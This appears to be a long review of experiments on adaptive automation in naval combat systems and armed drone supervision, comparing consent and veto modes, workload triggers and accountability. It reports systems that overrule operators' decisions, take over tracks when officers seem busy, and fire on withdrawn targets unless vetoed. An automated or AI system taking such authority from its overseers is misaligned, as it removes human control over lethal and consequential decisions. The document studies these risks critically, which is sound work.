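Each level applies to one task on one set of tracks. De Greef and Arciszewski found it hard to divide work by task alone, because a task such as identification involves a separate job for each track, and some are much easier than others. Neerincx shows the alternative as a chart with a track attribute on each axis, divided into regions for ADVICE, CONSENT and VETO. If the attributes were distance and speed, the machine might identify slow, distant ships under VETO while the officer identified fast aircraft near the ship with only ADVICE. When the officer became busy, the VETO region would grow to include tracks that had been under CONSENT.

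Working agreements, as Arciszewski and colleagues call them, limit this movement. Before the mission, the end user sets the lowest and highest levels of automation that the machine may use. For example, an officer could let the identification of merchant ships vary between CONSENT and SYSTEM but keep decisions to fire at ADVICE, however busy the ship became. The agreements are meant to prevent "unwanted appropriation of responsibility by the machine".

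### What makes the system switch

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish local aiding, which deals with one neglected track, from global aiding, which relieves an overloaded operator.

Local aiding begins when little time remains to act on a track. At sea, the system can usually work out the remaining time from distance:

time left = (current range − critical range) / closing speed

One critical range is the identification safety range, by which the crew should have identified an approaching craft. Another is a weapon's minimum range, inside which the crew can no longer use it. If the identification safety range is 40 km and an unidentified aircraft is 60 km away, approaching at 250 meters per second, the officer has 80 seconds to identify it. If the time runs out, the machine takes over the task for that track. De Greef and Arciszewski call this a safety net for operators who are distracted,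 have tunnel vision or have dismissed the track as unimportant.

They also mention an operator who puts off a decision with serious consequences. This case is harder because an officer may have good reason to wait for a radio reply before calling an aircraft hostile. A trigger based on range cannot distinguish that officer from one who has forgotten the aircraft. The working agreement matters most for decisions to fire, where the machine could override a deliberate choice to hold back.

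Global aiding responds to the operator's total workload. The machine takes over the tracks that the operator can give up with the least loss of situation awareness. It returns work when the workload falls, since too little work also makes attention lapse. This requires a continuous estimate of how busy the operator is.

### Estimating workload

The Dutch system estimates workload from the operator's performance and from the situation around the ship. It measures performance by the number of differences between the two world views and by the operator's average response time to signals. A growing number of differences suggests that the operator is falling behind.

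De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, tested response time alone as a trigger for giving the machine more authority, using recordings from an earlier trial. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge a signal. They added the standard error of that average, 3 seconds, to get a threshold of 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, the officer exceeded it on seven of 21 signals.

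That threshold is too sensitive if it applies to single responses. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, which is much smaller than the normal variation between responses. Only two of the 21 responses fell within 3 seconds of the average. Signals were also scarce. The timeline shows more than seven minutes without one, during which the system would have had no new data on the officer's performance. Later, five signals came within seven seconds.

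De Greef and Arciszewski therefore added measures of the situation, which are always available. These are the total number of tracks, the number of different objects and tasks the operator must switch between, and the number of difficult tracks (unknown, suspect or hostile). The system can also project the tracks' courses to predict how many will enter the operator's sector in the next few minutes, so that it can offer help before performance drops.

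An experiment with 18 students supported the basic idea. The students handled scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. De Greef and Arciszewski found that the students' workload ratings rose significantly at each step. Since the total number of tracks and the number of hostile tracks rose together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

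Naval personnel behaved differently in a second experiment, in which four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy each faced traditional warfare scenarios and counter-smuggling scenarios with a possible terrorist attack. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks and more unidentified ones, and responses were slower. Yet participants rated their workload about the same in both (p = 0.31). They had apparently kept it comfortable by attending to a smaller area around the ship. One admitted that his rating should often have been the maximum because "he did not get all the work done".

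This is a problem for any system that relies on operators to report overload, since an operator can feel fine while missing things at the edge of the map. Performance measures can mislead too. The warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, probably because they were trained to concentrate on dangerous tracks and leave the easy ones to an assistant, but in these trials they worked alone. A trigger that counts unanswered signals could therefore go off when an officer is setting sensible priorities and isn't overloaded.

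### The trial with eight naval officers

The same eight people also took part in a test of whether switching modes helps. They worked at a realistic workstation with four touch screens, where they built a picture of the surrounding traffic, defended the ship, steered it and directed a helicopter. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. According to Neerincx, the system either stayed in CONSENT throughout or adapted its level, and the adaptive version had three configurations.

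*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reported an overall efficiency effect of 60%, which rose to 65% in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios, apparently the smuggling ones. "Efficiency" probably means the time taken to identify tracks. Neerincx reports that identification was significantly faster with the adaptive system, for all tracks (p = 0.002) and for hostile ones (p = 0.04). Correctness, workload and situation awareness did not change.

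A 60% effect could mean that identification took 60% less time, so that 100 seconds became 40, or that it went 60% faster, so that 100 seconds became 62.5. Either way, the officers themselves may not have worked faster. If the average included tracks that the machine identified almost at once, handing it 60% of the tracks would cut the average by about 60%, even if the officers took as long as before over the rest. The ship would still get its picture sooner, but the gain would come from delegation.

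The trial also had no condition in which the system stayed in VETO, so it cannot separate the benefit of switching at the right moment from the benefit of letting the machine do more. A fixed VETO setting might have been as fast or faster. The advantage of switching should appear in the operator's situation awareness, which constant VETO might reduce over a long watch, but 20-minute scenarios leave little time for that to happen.

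The study found no side effects among its eight participants, which is weak evidence that there are none. A problem that affects one officer in ten would be absent from 43% of groups that size. Each person completed several runs, and the degrees of freedom in the main test imply that the analysis treated these runs as independent, which can make a result look stronger than it is. The large gain in speed probably holds despite this. The finding that correctness did not change is less certain, because a small sample can easily miss a modest rise in wrong identities.

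In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a study of 28 military personnel, Mullins and Fiore (2025) define efficiency as the balance between workload and performance. The Dutch system also did well by that definition, since speed rose while workload stayed level. But if officers hold their workload steady by dropping tasks, it is hard to tell from a level rating how much the machine relieved them.

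### Who agreed to the switch

Automatic switching changes the effect of an operator's inaction. An officer who leaves a track alone under CONSENT can expect its identity to stay the same. If the system moves that track to VETO while the officer is busy elsewhere, the same inaction lets the machine's identification of the track take effect. VETO does send an alert, but slow responses to signals are one trigger for the switch, so the alert comes when the system has just estimated that the officer can't keep up with signals. To use the veto, the officer needs to see at a glance which level governs each track.

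The switch also affects the comparison that CONSENT depends on, because once the machine writes the identity it has given a track into the user's view, the two views agree even if the officer has never looked at the track. With fewer differences, the officer seems to be coping better. If the system then returns the work, the officer takes charge of tracks they know little about. Neerincx proposes that the system label every track it handled at a higher level, so that the officer can inspect it afterwards.

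Neerincx also reports that the system sometimes overruled users after they had made a decision. The officer had then done the check, which was their task responsibility, but the system determined the result. An investigator who saw only the final identity in the "user world view" could easily blame the officer for it. A fair inquiry would need a record of who made each entry, when, and which level was in force.

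Working agreements settle part of the question of accountability, because somebody has accepted the limits in advance. That person may not be the one on duty, since naval watches last about eight hours and an officer who takes over may inherit limits that a colleague chose. The limits also do not determine when the machine changes level within them. If the designer decides that a response time of 35.9 seconds indicates overload, that choice helps determine which identities the officer never checks. The designer and the commander who accepted the system would then share in accountability for the threshold, even if the officer had agreed to the range of levels.

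Recent work treats the transfer of control as a design problem. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, concludes that the effects of greater autonomy depend on how smoothly responsibility shifts and whether the person can stay aware of what is happening. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a testbed, STAR-SKY, in which the system asks before switching. A person flies a simulated Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air and works with a drone. In the "dynamic" condition, an AI system recommends that it take over altitude and heading, and the pilot accepts or rejects the recommendation. The switch therefore requires the pilot's consent, although the AI flies by itself afterwards.

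Pilots missed 33.3% of strikes without assistance, 12.5% with an autopilot they switched on themselves and 8.3% with the dynamic system. Their average workload in the same three conditions was 14.4, 13.4 and 12.6 out of 20. The paper doesn't report the number of participants or any significance test. Judging from the averages, there were probably about eight flights in each condition, perhaps four people flying each twice. With three targets per flight, pilots would have missed eight, three and two of 24 strikes, so the dynamic system would have beaten the autopilot by one strike. Practice could explain that difference, because pilots flew the dynamic condition last in each round and the mission stayed largely the same.

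Asking first makes the transfer of authority explicit, but it requires attention. De Greef and Arciszewski had argued against leaving the switch to operators because an overloaded person is likely to neglect one more task. STAR-SKY's designers foresee a similar difficulty and say the AI may bypass the pilot's choice and take direct control when time is very short. A pilot would need to know beforehand when that exception applies.

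TNO's newer work moves more of the decision to before the mission. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The boats gather and interpret information largely by themselves, and propose ranked actions for the operator to choose from. They carry out routine maneuvers without asking, but need human approval for dangerous or escalatory actions. The crew can configure these settings in advance and lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. Two naval experts assessed the first designs and two others assessed the mixed version. They preferred different levels of autonomy for different stages of a decision, but the claimed benefits still need a proper test. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that configurable modes may leave operators unsure who is in control.

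Under "human-approved execution", the system acts after the operator explicitly approves or after a visible countdown expires. The countdown really gives the operator a veto, although the design classifies this setting as "in the loop". Locking a dangerous task to this setting would therefore not guarantee that a person had decided anything. To guarantee that, the working agreement would also have to specify that an expired countdown cancels the action.

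## US Air Force experiments on consent and exception

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment for the US Air Force that gave early support to consent mode in drone supervision. Participants performed better with consent than with manual control or management by exception, which is veto mode. Later studies used other tasks and larger samples, and in the most complete of these comparisons, consent and veto produced about the same accuracy.

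### The 2002 experiment

Twelve people carried out a simulated target acquisition mission with one, two and four drones, in manual, consent and veto modes. An agent, which the paper calls a decision aid, recommended what to do. Its recommendations were always right for one group of participants and wrong 5% of the time for the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate it was. The researchers measured how efficiently each mission went and how many of the wrong recommendations participants detected, and asked them to rate workload, situation awareness and trust.

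Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe the result as a clear performance advantage for consent over both other modes. The effect of the mode on the ratings, however, depended on the number of drones and the agent's accuracy.

Ruff and colleagues thought the main difficulty in supervising several drones was keeping the human "in the loop" about what they were all doing. That suggests an explanation like the one for the 2022 reconnaissance experiment, that consent gives operators both some spare time and a reason to look.

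The explanation works better for the imperfect agent than for the perfect one. Let p be the share of the agent's recommendations that are right, and let d and f be, as in the earlier review-rate example, the share of checked errors that the operator corrects and the share of checked right answers that the operator spoils. Checking then alters the accuracy of an average item by

(1 − p) × d − p × f

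An operator who corrects 80% of the errors they check improves on an agent that is 60% accurate, unless they also make more than 53% of its right answers wrong. That limit falls to 20% for an agent that is 80% accurate and to about 4% for one that is 95% accurate. If the agent is always right, checking can only introduce errors. So if consent beat veto in the group whose agent was always right, the reason can't be that consent helped people catch errors.

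Time may be a better explanation. Under consent, the agent can act as soon as the operator approves, whereas under veto it has to wait for the veto window to close unless the interface also allows early approval. If the window is 20 seconds and an approval takes five, consent is 15 seconds faster on every item, but only while the operator is free to answer. The sample was also small. With about six people at each accuracy level and one wrong recommendation in 20, there were few errors to show how well each mode caught them.

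*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a later Air Force Research Laboratory study of a display for switching from one drone's camera to another's. The display flew out to a synthetic view from about 12,000 feet, then flew in to the new camera's picture. In the automatic version, it paused at the high view for two seconds before continuing. In the semi-automatic version, it waited until the operator pressed a button, and the operator could turn the virtual camera in the meantime. The results favored leaving this step to the operator, but Ruff and Calhoun add that a longer pause in the automatic version might have done just as well, so the benefit may have come from extra time rather than control. Researchers would need to vary the length of the veto window to separate these two effects when comparing consent with veto.

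### More drones and slower answers

The laboratory also built a testbed called MIIIRO, with a map of the drones' routes on one screen and a queue of their photographs on the other. In two evaluations using it, participants preferred to respond manually rather than rely on the automation. That habit can remove most of the difference between the modes, because if an operator answers every item before the timer runs out, the agent never acts on its own and the veto window serves only as a deadline.

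*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (2004) reports that an earlier study on MIIIRO found no significant difference between two and four drones except in combination with other factors. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre therefore had 24 Air Force Academy cadets supervise three drones and five drones, in either order, for eight minutes each. In one task, which worked by consent, the computer proposed a new route for a drone, and the cadet accepted it unless it passed through a threat zone or crossed another drone's route.

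| | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Time to answer a route proposal | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to respond to an unidentified aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Warning-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Workload rating | 4.17 | 6.96 |

Every difference except the one for tanks was significant at p < 0.001. The cadets kept up their accuracy on the images but slowed down even on unidentified aircraft, which were their top priority. They also made more than twice as many mistakes in recalling which symbols had been on the map.

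Slower answers matter more under veto than they seem to from these averages. Suppose three route proposals arrive together, each with a 20-second veto window. An operator who needs 6.1 seconds for each answers the third after 18.3 seconds. At 7.7 seconds each, the third answer comes after 23.1 seconds, when the drone has already taken its new route. Under consent, the drone would have stayed on its old route until the operator answered, about three seconds longer.

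The task and the display also affect how many drones one person can handle. Porat and colleagues studied five experienced military operators who monitored the health of several drones. With a paper checklist and one drone's data on the screen at a time, they took five minutes to check each drone. When the designers put all the drones on one screen and flagged abnormal values, the time fell to two minutes and stayed there when the number of drones rose from five to ten.

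### Checking the routes

The laboratory's next series used a simulation called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), in which researchers could set the level of autonomy separately for several tasks. In the first experiment, participants planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of autonomy. They took longer when automation was high because they checked the recommendations of an agent they knew to be imperfect. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that an interface must show the agent's reasons clearly, especially at high levels of autonomy.

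The next experiment linked two tasks. When new targets appeared, participants first allocated them among the drones and then rerouted the drones to reach them. Each task had a low setting, which left more choices to the participant, and a high setting, in which the agent did more of the steps. On average, participants finished both tasks faster when the two settings were similar. Because participants had reported fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and harder tasks. Similar settings again led to better performance on several tasks.

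Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. The low and high settings were not consent and veto, but the same mistake could easily occur between those two modes. If allocation runs under consent and routing under veto, an operator who has just approved an allocation may expect the agent to wait for approval before changing the routes too. Giving each function its own level of autonomy may therefore suit the individual tasks but confuse an operator who has to move between them.

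### Consent and veto side by side

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, used ALOA to compare consent and veto. After about an hour of training, 101 students each supervised four drones for an hour in one of the two modes. About half had 14 tasks a minute, and the others had six. The additional tasks were secondary ones, such as answering questions in a chat window, and everyone had the same number of images to judge.

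In the image analysis task, participants counted the green diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols in an image, and the agent highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the weapon release task, they had to tell enemy tanks in an image from friendly ones that differed slightly in width and barrel length, and judge whether the agent had marked the enemy tanks correctly. The agent recommended whether to authorize the strike. It was right 80% of the time on both tasks. Participants had 30 seconds for each count and 20 for each strike decision. If they did not respond in time, the item lapsed under consent, while under veto the agent was supposed to act on its own recommendation.

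Only two of the measures differed significantly between the modes. Busier missions had a wider effect:

| Measure | Veto compared with consent | Busy compared with quiet mission |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference | Lower (77.1% against 80.9%) |
| Reliance (items on which participants followed the agent) | Higher (75.6% against 72.8%) | Lower for weapon release (70.5% against 75.4%) |
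| Items never opened, per task | More (7.1 against 5.1) | More (8.4 against 3.9) |
| Workload, out of 100 | No significant difference | Higher (57.1 against 46.2) |
| Distress | No significant difference | Rose during the mission |
| Trust in the agent | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Lin had expected veto to improve accuracy, and suggests that the two modes may have been too similar for workload or stress to differ. Alternatively, participants in veto mode may have shifted the attention they saved to secondary tasks, leaving their total workload unchanged.

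The students' accuracy was unimpressive in both modes. They averaged 75.7% on weapon release, lower than the agent would have scored alone, and 82.3% on image analysis, slightly better than the agent. The strike decision had only two possible answers, so their errors can be estimated. The students followed the agent on about 73% of these items. If they had answered every item, they would have overridden about 16 correct recommendations and only 11 wrong ones out of 100. Some of the 16 were probably items that nobody answered in time, but the students still seem to have had too much difficulty telling the tanks apart for their corrections to help.

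The higher reliance under veto is weaker evidence than it looks because the two modes were scored differently. Under consent, Lin's formula includes unanswered items in the total, which lowers the score, but under veto it has no category for them. An operator who answered 90 of 100 items and followed the agent on 72 of them would score 72% under consent. Under veto, the same behavior would score 80% if the formula left out the other ten items, or 82% if it treated them as agreement. Either difference is much larger than the one Lin measured. On average, the students also did not rely on the agent too much, since someone who accepted all its right answers and rejected all its wrong ones would have followed it 80% of the time.

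A log that records only whether the final answer matched the agent's would be equally poor evidence of responsibility, because the entry would be the same for an operator who studied the tanks and agreed with the agent as for one who never opened the picture.

Accuracy has a similar problem. An unanswered item counted against the participant under consent but not under veto, which should have given veto an advantage. Veto did no better, perhaps because participants judged slightly worse in that mode, or because a difference of a few points was too small to detect. The performance tests covered about 95 people, judging from their degrees of freedom, and each person worked in only one mode.

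Participants left about four more items unopened per hour under veto, across the two tasks. This was the clearest change in behavior, but it only just reached significance. Lin recorded response times but did not analyze them, so it is unclear whether participants who opened an item decided early or let the timer run. Either would be reasonable under veto, since an operator who agrees with the agent gains nothing by answering, except perhaps clearing the item from the screen.

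Lin suggests that consent may be preferable because of the unopened items. That depends on whether the agent could act on an item before anyone opened it. Lin describes the veto as taking effect when the time runs out, but also warns that the automation "cannot function until the operator initiates the mission". If the agent could not act on unopened items, they were lost in both modes, and veto had no advantage when the operator was too busy to look. If it could, the 7.1 unopened items per task under veto would have produced about 5.7 correct answers and 1.4 wrong ones, while the 5.1 under consent would have produced none. On weapon release, the wrong answers could include attacks on friendly tanks that no person had looked at.

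### A less accurate agent and a longer watch

The agent's accuracy mattered more than the mode. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, gave 131 students the same two image tasks for two hours, always in consent mode. The agent was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of them and 60% of the time for the other 64. The 60% rate was deliberately poor. Wohleber cites a review of 20 studies which found that automation less than about 70% reliable is worse than none.

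Students with the better agent were more accurate on both tasks and followed its recommendations much more often. They rated their workload at 32.3 out of 100, compared with 39.7 for students with the poor agent. Distress did not differ between the groups, but worry rose among those with the poor agent. The agent's accuracy did not affect how many items students left unopened.

With the poor agent, accuracy on weapon release was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour to a low about two standard deviations below its starting level, and then recovered in the last 15 minutes. A short experiment would have missed this decline. With the better agent, the largest drop was about half that size. Accuracy on the easier counting task held up much better. Participants could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have prompted a final effort. Having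 too little to do tired the operators. They rated their workload as low, but their task engagement, a measure of energy and motivation, fell sharply in both groups.

On weapon release, participants followed the agent less as time went on, especially when it was unreliable. Wohleber had expected tired participants to save effort by following it more. Given the agent's accuracy, they relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. Wohleber's explanation is that evaluating the agent's recommendation is a task in itself, so tired people skip that task and judge only the picture.

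Under veto, the same fatigue could have the opposite effect, because when a participant ignores the agent, its answer goes through. Under consent, the participant still has to give an answer, and so decides without the agent's help. If people get tired of evaluating recommendations, they would therefore override more correct answers under consent and let more wrong ones through unchecked under veto. Wohleber did not test veto, and Lin's missions lasted only an hour, so this remains a prediction.

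A busy operator may also use the agent less. In Lin's experiment, participants followed its advice on strikes less often when they had more to do, although help would have been most useful then. Lin links this to wanting personal control. Very conscientious participants relied on the agent least in the busy missions, and also left fewer strike decisions unopened. But unanswered items probably explain some of the fall in reliance, since they lower the reliance score under consent and were most common in those missions.

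Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that highly distressed participants were less accurate only when the agent had low reliability. Wohleber's results for weapon release followed the same pattern, and distressed participants with the better agent even tended to be somewhat more accurate. A reliable agent may therefore keep an operator's stress from making decisions less accurate. However, more distressed participants in Wohleber's study left more items unopened, whatever the agent's accuracy.

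### Students, tank pictures and frequent errors

The experiments favour consent, but only on some measures. Consent gave better performance in the 2002 mission. In Lin's simulation it left fewer items unopened than veto, with no measurable difference in accuracy, workload, stress or trust. The studies provide little evidence about response time under the two modes, because the slower routing that Ruff and Calhoun describe came from a comparison of other levels of autonomy, and the cadets' slower answers came from adding drones.

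Students with an hour of training are a poor guide to how much a professional crew would gain from checking. Trained operators should recognize more of the agent's errors and override fewer of its correct answers, so a mode that makes them check should be more valuable. Lin's data offer some slight support for this, since participants who rated themselves as expert players of shooting games were more accurate on weapon release, followed the agent more often and left fewer items unopened. But experience might also lead operators to skip items they consider routine. Porat and colleagues worked with experienced operators throughout, but studied how many drones they could manage and how to divide the work, and did not compare consent and veto.

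The tasks were also unusually self-contained. Each picture contained everything needed to count the diamonds, and a cadet could check a proposed route against two rules. An operator who must decide whether a real vehicle is hostile may need to ask another unit, review earlier video or wait to see where the vehicle goes. Twenty seconds could be ample for a self-contained task but far too short for that decision. Lin gave each task one fixed time limit, and the task with the shorter limit was also harder, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the tasks was due to time.

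The agents' error rates may be the most serious limit of these experiments. In the ALOA experiments on image tasks, the agent was wrong on between 13% and 40% of items, and Wohleber's participants had already seen its mistakes in practice. As in the 2022 experiment, frequent errors gave people a reason to keep checking. If an agent is 99% accurate, an operator who corrects 80% of the errors they check improves the results only if they change fewer than one in 120 of its right answers to wrong ones.

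Researchers have begun to test rarer errors outside drone supervision. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) had 45 people work on simultaneous tasks with automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, at levels from manual to fully automatic. Performance generally improved with both reliability and the level of automation. However, a drone team's rare errors may do far more harm than its average score suggests. Measuring how often operators still catch them would take many hours of veto missions.

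## A simulated strike mission with thirty seconds to veto

In Lin's simulation, authorizing a strike meant judging a single picture. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues at MIT simulated a whole mission around that decision, with one operator supervising four armed drones. In one version, the software fired automatically unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. Overall scores were highest with that version, but it also led to more wrong strikes than two of the three versions with less automated support.

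### Four drones and a changing list of targets

In the simulation, MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), the operator had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets in an attack on enemy air defenses. The drones flew themselves along routes planned before launch. An air tasking order, the military schedule that assigns aircraft to targets, set a time for each strike.

At each target, the drone had a 10-second window to arm its weapon, followed immediately by a 20-second window to fire. Arming and firing each took three to seven seconds. A drone that arrived on time but received no command to fire kept circling and lost the target when the window closed. After some strikes, the drone spent 45 seconds photographing the damage.

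The original routes would have met every deadline with 30 seconds to spare. The operator's work came from changes to the plan, such as a new target, a new threat zone on a drone's route, a drone that had to return to base, or an order to leave a target alone. Every participant did one session with seven such changes and one with 13, in which two or three could arrive within a minute. They also answered commanders' questions in a chat window, and the study used their response times to measure their spare attention.

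Mitchell and colleagues chose 12 people with some military, flying or drone experience. Nine were serving Air Force officers or reserve officer trainees, but none had flown a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, three people worked at each of four levels of support.

| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired | If the operator did nothing at a target |
|---|---|---|---|
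| Manual | A table of targets and times | Operator | The drone circled and missed its deadline |
| Passive | The same information as a colored timeline | Operator | The drone circled and missed its deadline |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and delays suggested | Operator | The drone circled and missed its deadline |
| Veto ("super active") | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | Software | The drone fired |

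At the first three levels, the operator released weapons manually. At the active level, the system gave advice about the schedule but not about whether to fire. Mitchell and colleagues left out consent because they thought it too similar to the active and veto levels. Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, later treated the active level as the nearest match to the consent mode of the Air Force experiments. But accepting a suggested delay is very different from approving a strike. The experiment compared veto only with manual firing, so it doesn't show whether requiring consent for each shot would have been better than either.

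At the veto level, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before it armed or fired. The box showed the target and the time remaining, and the operator could click it to cancel the action. The software checked that the drone was over its assigned target and within the time window, but not whether a commander had just withdrawn the target. An order withdrawing a target arrived as a red chat message with a sound, and the operator then had to cancel the action or take the target off the drone's route.

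A wrong strike in MAUVE was therefore an attack on a target that an order had removed from the list. The software carried out an instruction that had been correct a minute or two earlier. The summary of the 2005 report calls such targets "friendly", but nobody in the simulation had to tell friend from enemy.

### The scores and the wrong strikes

Mitchell and colleagues ranked the levels on each measure and tested whether the level of support and the number of changes made a difference:

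| Measure | Best | Worst | Effect of support level | Effect of more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Veto | Active | p = 0.076 | p = 0.001 |
| Total time drones spent waiting | Veto | Active | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Targets wrongly destroyed | Passive, active | Manual, veto | p = 0.878 | p = 0.034 |
| Rated workload | Veto, passive | Manual, active | p = 0.779 | p < 0.001 |
| Time taken to answer questions | Passive | Manual | p = 0.002 | p = 0.003 |

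Support level narrowly missed having a significant effect on the overall score at the usual 0.05 threshold. In the busy sessions, veto operators scored significantly higher than active ones (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than manual or passive ones. In the quiet sessions, scores did not differ between the four levels.

Drones wrongly destroyed eight targets in the experiment, one in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. Each quiet session nominally offered two chances for this error and each busy session three, so the error rate was about 4% in quiet sessions and 19% in busy ones. The manual group made the most of these errors, followed by the veto group, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest.

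These differences are tiny in absolute terms. If that ranking describes the seven errors in the busy sessions, the veto group must have made one to three more errors than the passive group. Another count gives a figure in the same range. The three veto operators nominally had 15 chances between them over both sessions, and Mitchell and colleagues mention 13 correctly cancelled strikes. That would leave two wrong strikes, although the real number of chances varied because a drone first had to reach the target.

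A manual operator had to press the fire button to destroy a withdrawn target, while a veto operator could make the same error by missing the cancellation message or by reading it and failing to act in time. Their task responsibility was similar, since veto operators still had to judge whether each shot was appropriate. But in the veto case, investigators would also have to ask why the designer sent the cancellation to the operator as a chat message and not to the software that was about to fire. They might also ask about the commander, because the order to cancel usually came only shortly before the strike.

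### How the best average can hide the gravest errors

Automatic firing helps at most targets because they remain valid and a busy operator can forget a drone that is waiting over its target. A commander withdraws a few targets, however, and the software will wrongly fire on each of these unless the operator steps in. All of the gravest errors occur at the withdrawn targets, but the average score depends mainly on the valid ones.

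The scoring formula gave those errors little weight. Correctly destroying a target earned 22.5 to 67.5 points depending on its priority and difficulty, or 45 if both were medium. Destroying a withdrawn target lost 45 points. The final score was the share of available points that the operator earned, scaled to 1,000. Judging from the values for targets and damage photographs, a perfect session earned roughly 1,000 to 1,100 points before scaling, so one wrong strike lowered the final score by only 40 to 45 points.

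Suppose one operator destroys 17 valid targets worth 45 points each and one withdrawn target, while another destroys 15 valid targets and spares the withdrawn one. With a 45-point penalty for the wrong strike, the first earns 17 × 45 − 45 = 720 points and the second 15 × 45 = 675. The first operator would stay ahead with any penalty below 90 points. If friendly troops had just moved into the withdrawn target, few commanders would prefer the first operator's result.

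Mitchell and colleagues considered this a double penalty because the operator lost points and also earned none for the strike. When proposing further work, they also said that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing a target. A single score can't establish how much worse, so researchers should report the number of wrong strikes alongside it to let readers apply their own weights.

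In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) write that veto mode can work well for shutting down a reactor that is close to a dangerous state, but can be dangerous in military command. They cite the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Much of the difference is that if nobody answers in time, the reactor shuts down, which is usually the cautious outcome, whereas the drone fires.

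### Two notices at once

Thirty seconds is enough to check one strike but may not be enough to check several. Suppose two drones announce at the same moment that they will fire in 30 seconds unless vetoed, and the operator needs 20 seconds to compare each target with the latest orders. The operator finishes the first check at 20 seconds and the second at 40, ten seconds after the second drone has fired. If a commander had withdrawn the second target, the operator would find out too late to veto the strike, despite working without a pause.

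For n notices that arrive together, the operator can finish every check within the veto window W only if the time per check, c, satisfies

n × c ≤ W

With a window of 30 seconds, this allows 15 seconds per check for two drones and 7.5 seconds for four.

MAUVE's separate arming step could give the operator slightly more time, because a drone had to arm before it could fire, and cancelling the arming also prevented the shot. If the arming notice appeared a full 30 seconds ahead and the drone was on time, the operator had about 40 seconds before the shot. The second check in the example would then end just as the drone fired. A drone that arrived late would have fired sooner after arming.

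Under consent, the same delay would hold the second drone's fire. In MAUVE's terms, the firing window would open at 30 seconds and close at 50. The operator would approve the second strike at 40 seconds. Firing takes at most seven seconds, so the drone would hit its target in time. If three notices had arrived together, the third check would end at 60 seconds and the target would be lost. Under veto, the third drone would have hit that target on schedule without anyone having checked the order.

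The harm also depends on the order in which the operator checks the targets. An operator who starts with the withdrawn target stops that strike under either mode, so a display that marked targets affected by recent orders could prevent more errors than a few extra seconds would. More time also helps. An Air Force follow-up that Mitchell and colleagues cite found higher workload and poorer performance with shorter time limits.

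The veto operators used a countdown box for only five of the 13 strikes they correctly called off. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues read this as a sign that the operators understood the situation well and were not just clicking on whatever box appeared. The operators may also have acted on the red message before any countdown began, in which case the message was a more important safeguard than the veto. A designer could build on this by sending the cancellation to the drone as well as to the operator, so that the software holds fire until the operator has dealt with it.

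Overload adds another danger, because some participants coped with the busy sessions by giving up on some of their drones. One operator left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets while the operator kept two others on course. Cummings and Mitchell found that concentrating on fewer drones worked better than trying to save all four and missing most deadlines. That strategy is relatively safe when an abandoned drone only circles, but under veto, one that is still on schedule keeps firing at the targets on its list.

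### Why workload forecasts did worst

Scores were lowest at the active level, which was supposed to prevent overload. At this level, the software searched up to 15 minutes ahead for periods when several drones would need to arm, fire or photograph damage at once. It highlighted these periods on the timeline, dimmed the rest, and suggested which targets to postpone.

The operator then had to request the delay, and the simulation approved or refused it at random. The probability of approval was

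P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance, one made five minutes ahead 49%, and one made a minute ahead 12%. Participants did not know the formula, but the experimenters had told them that early requests were more likely to succeed.

In the busy sessions, operators at the active level made 27 requests on average, almost one a minute. No other group averaged more than 16 in either kind of session. Operators often kept asking for a particular delay until they got it or ran out of time, and meanwhile neglected the other drones. Mitchell and colleagues blame this on people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

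That may be too harsh. Each reply took five seconds, so an operator could make a dozen requests in the last minute. If the requests' outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 58%. Repeated requests were therefore a fairly good way to get a delay, though a poor use of the operator's time when three other drones needed supervision. A delay could also make the drone late for its next targets.

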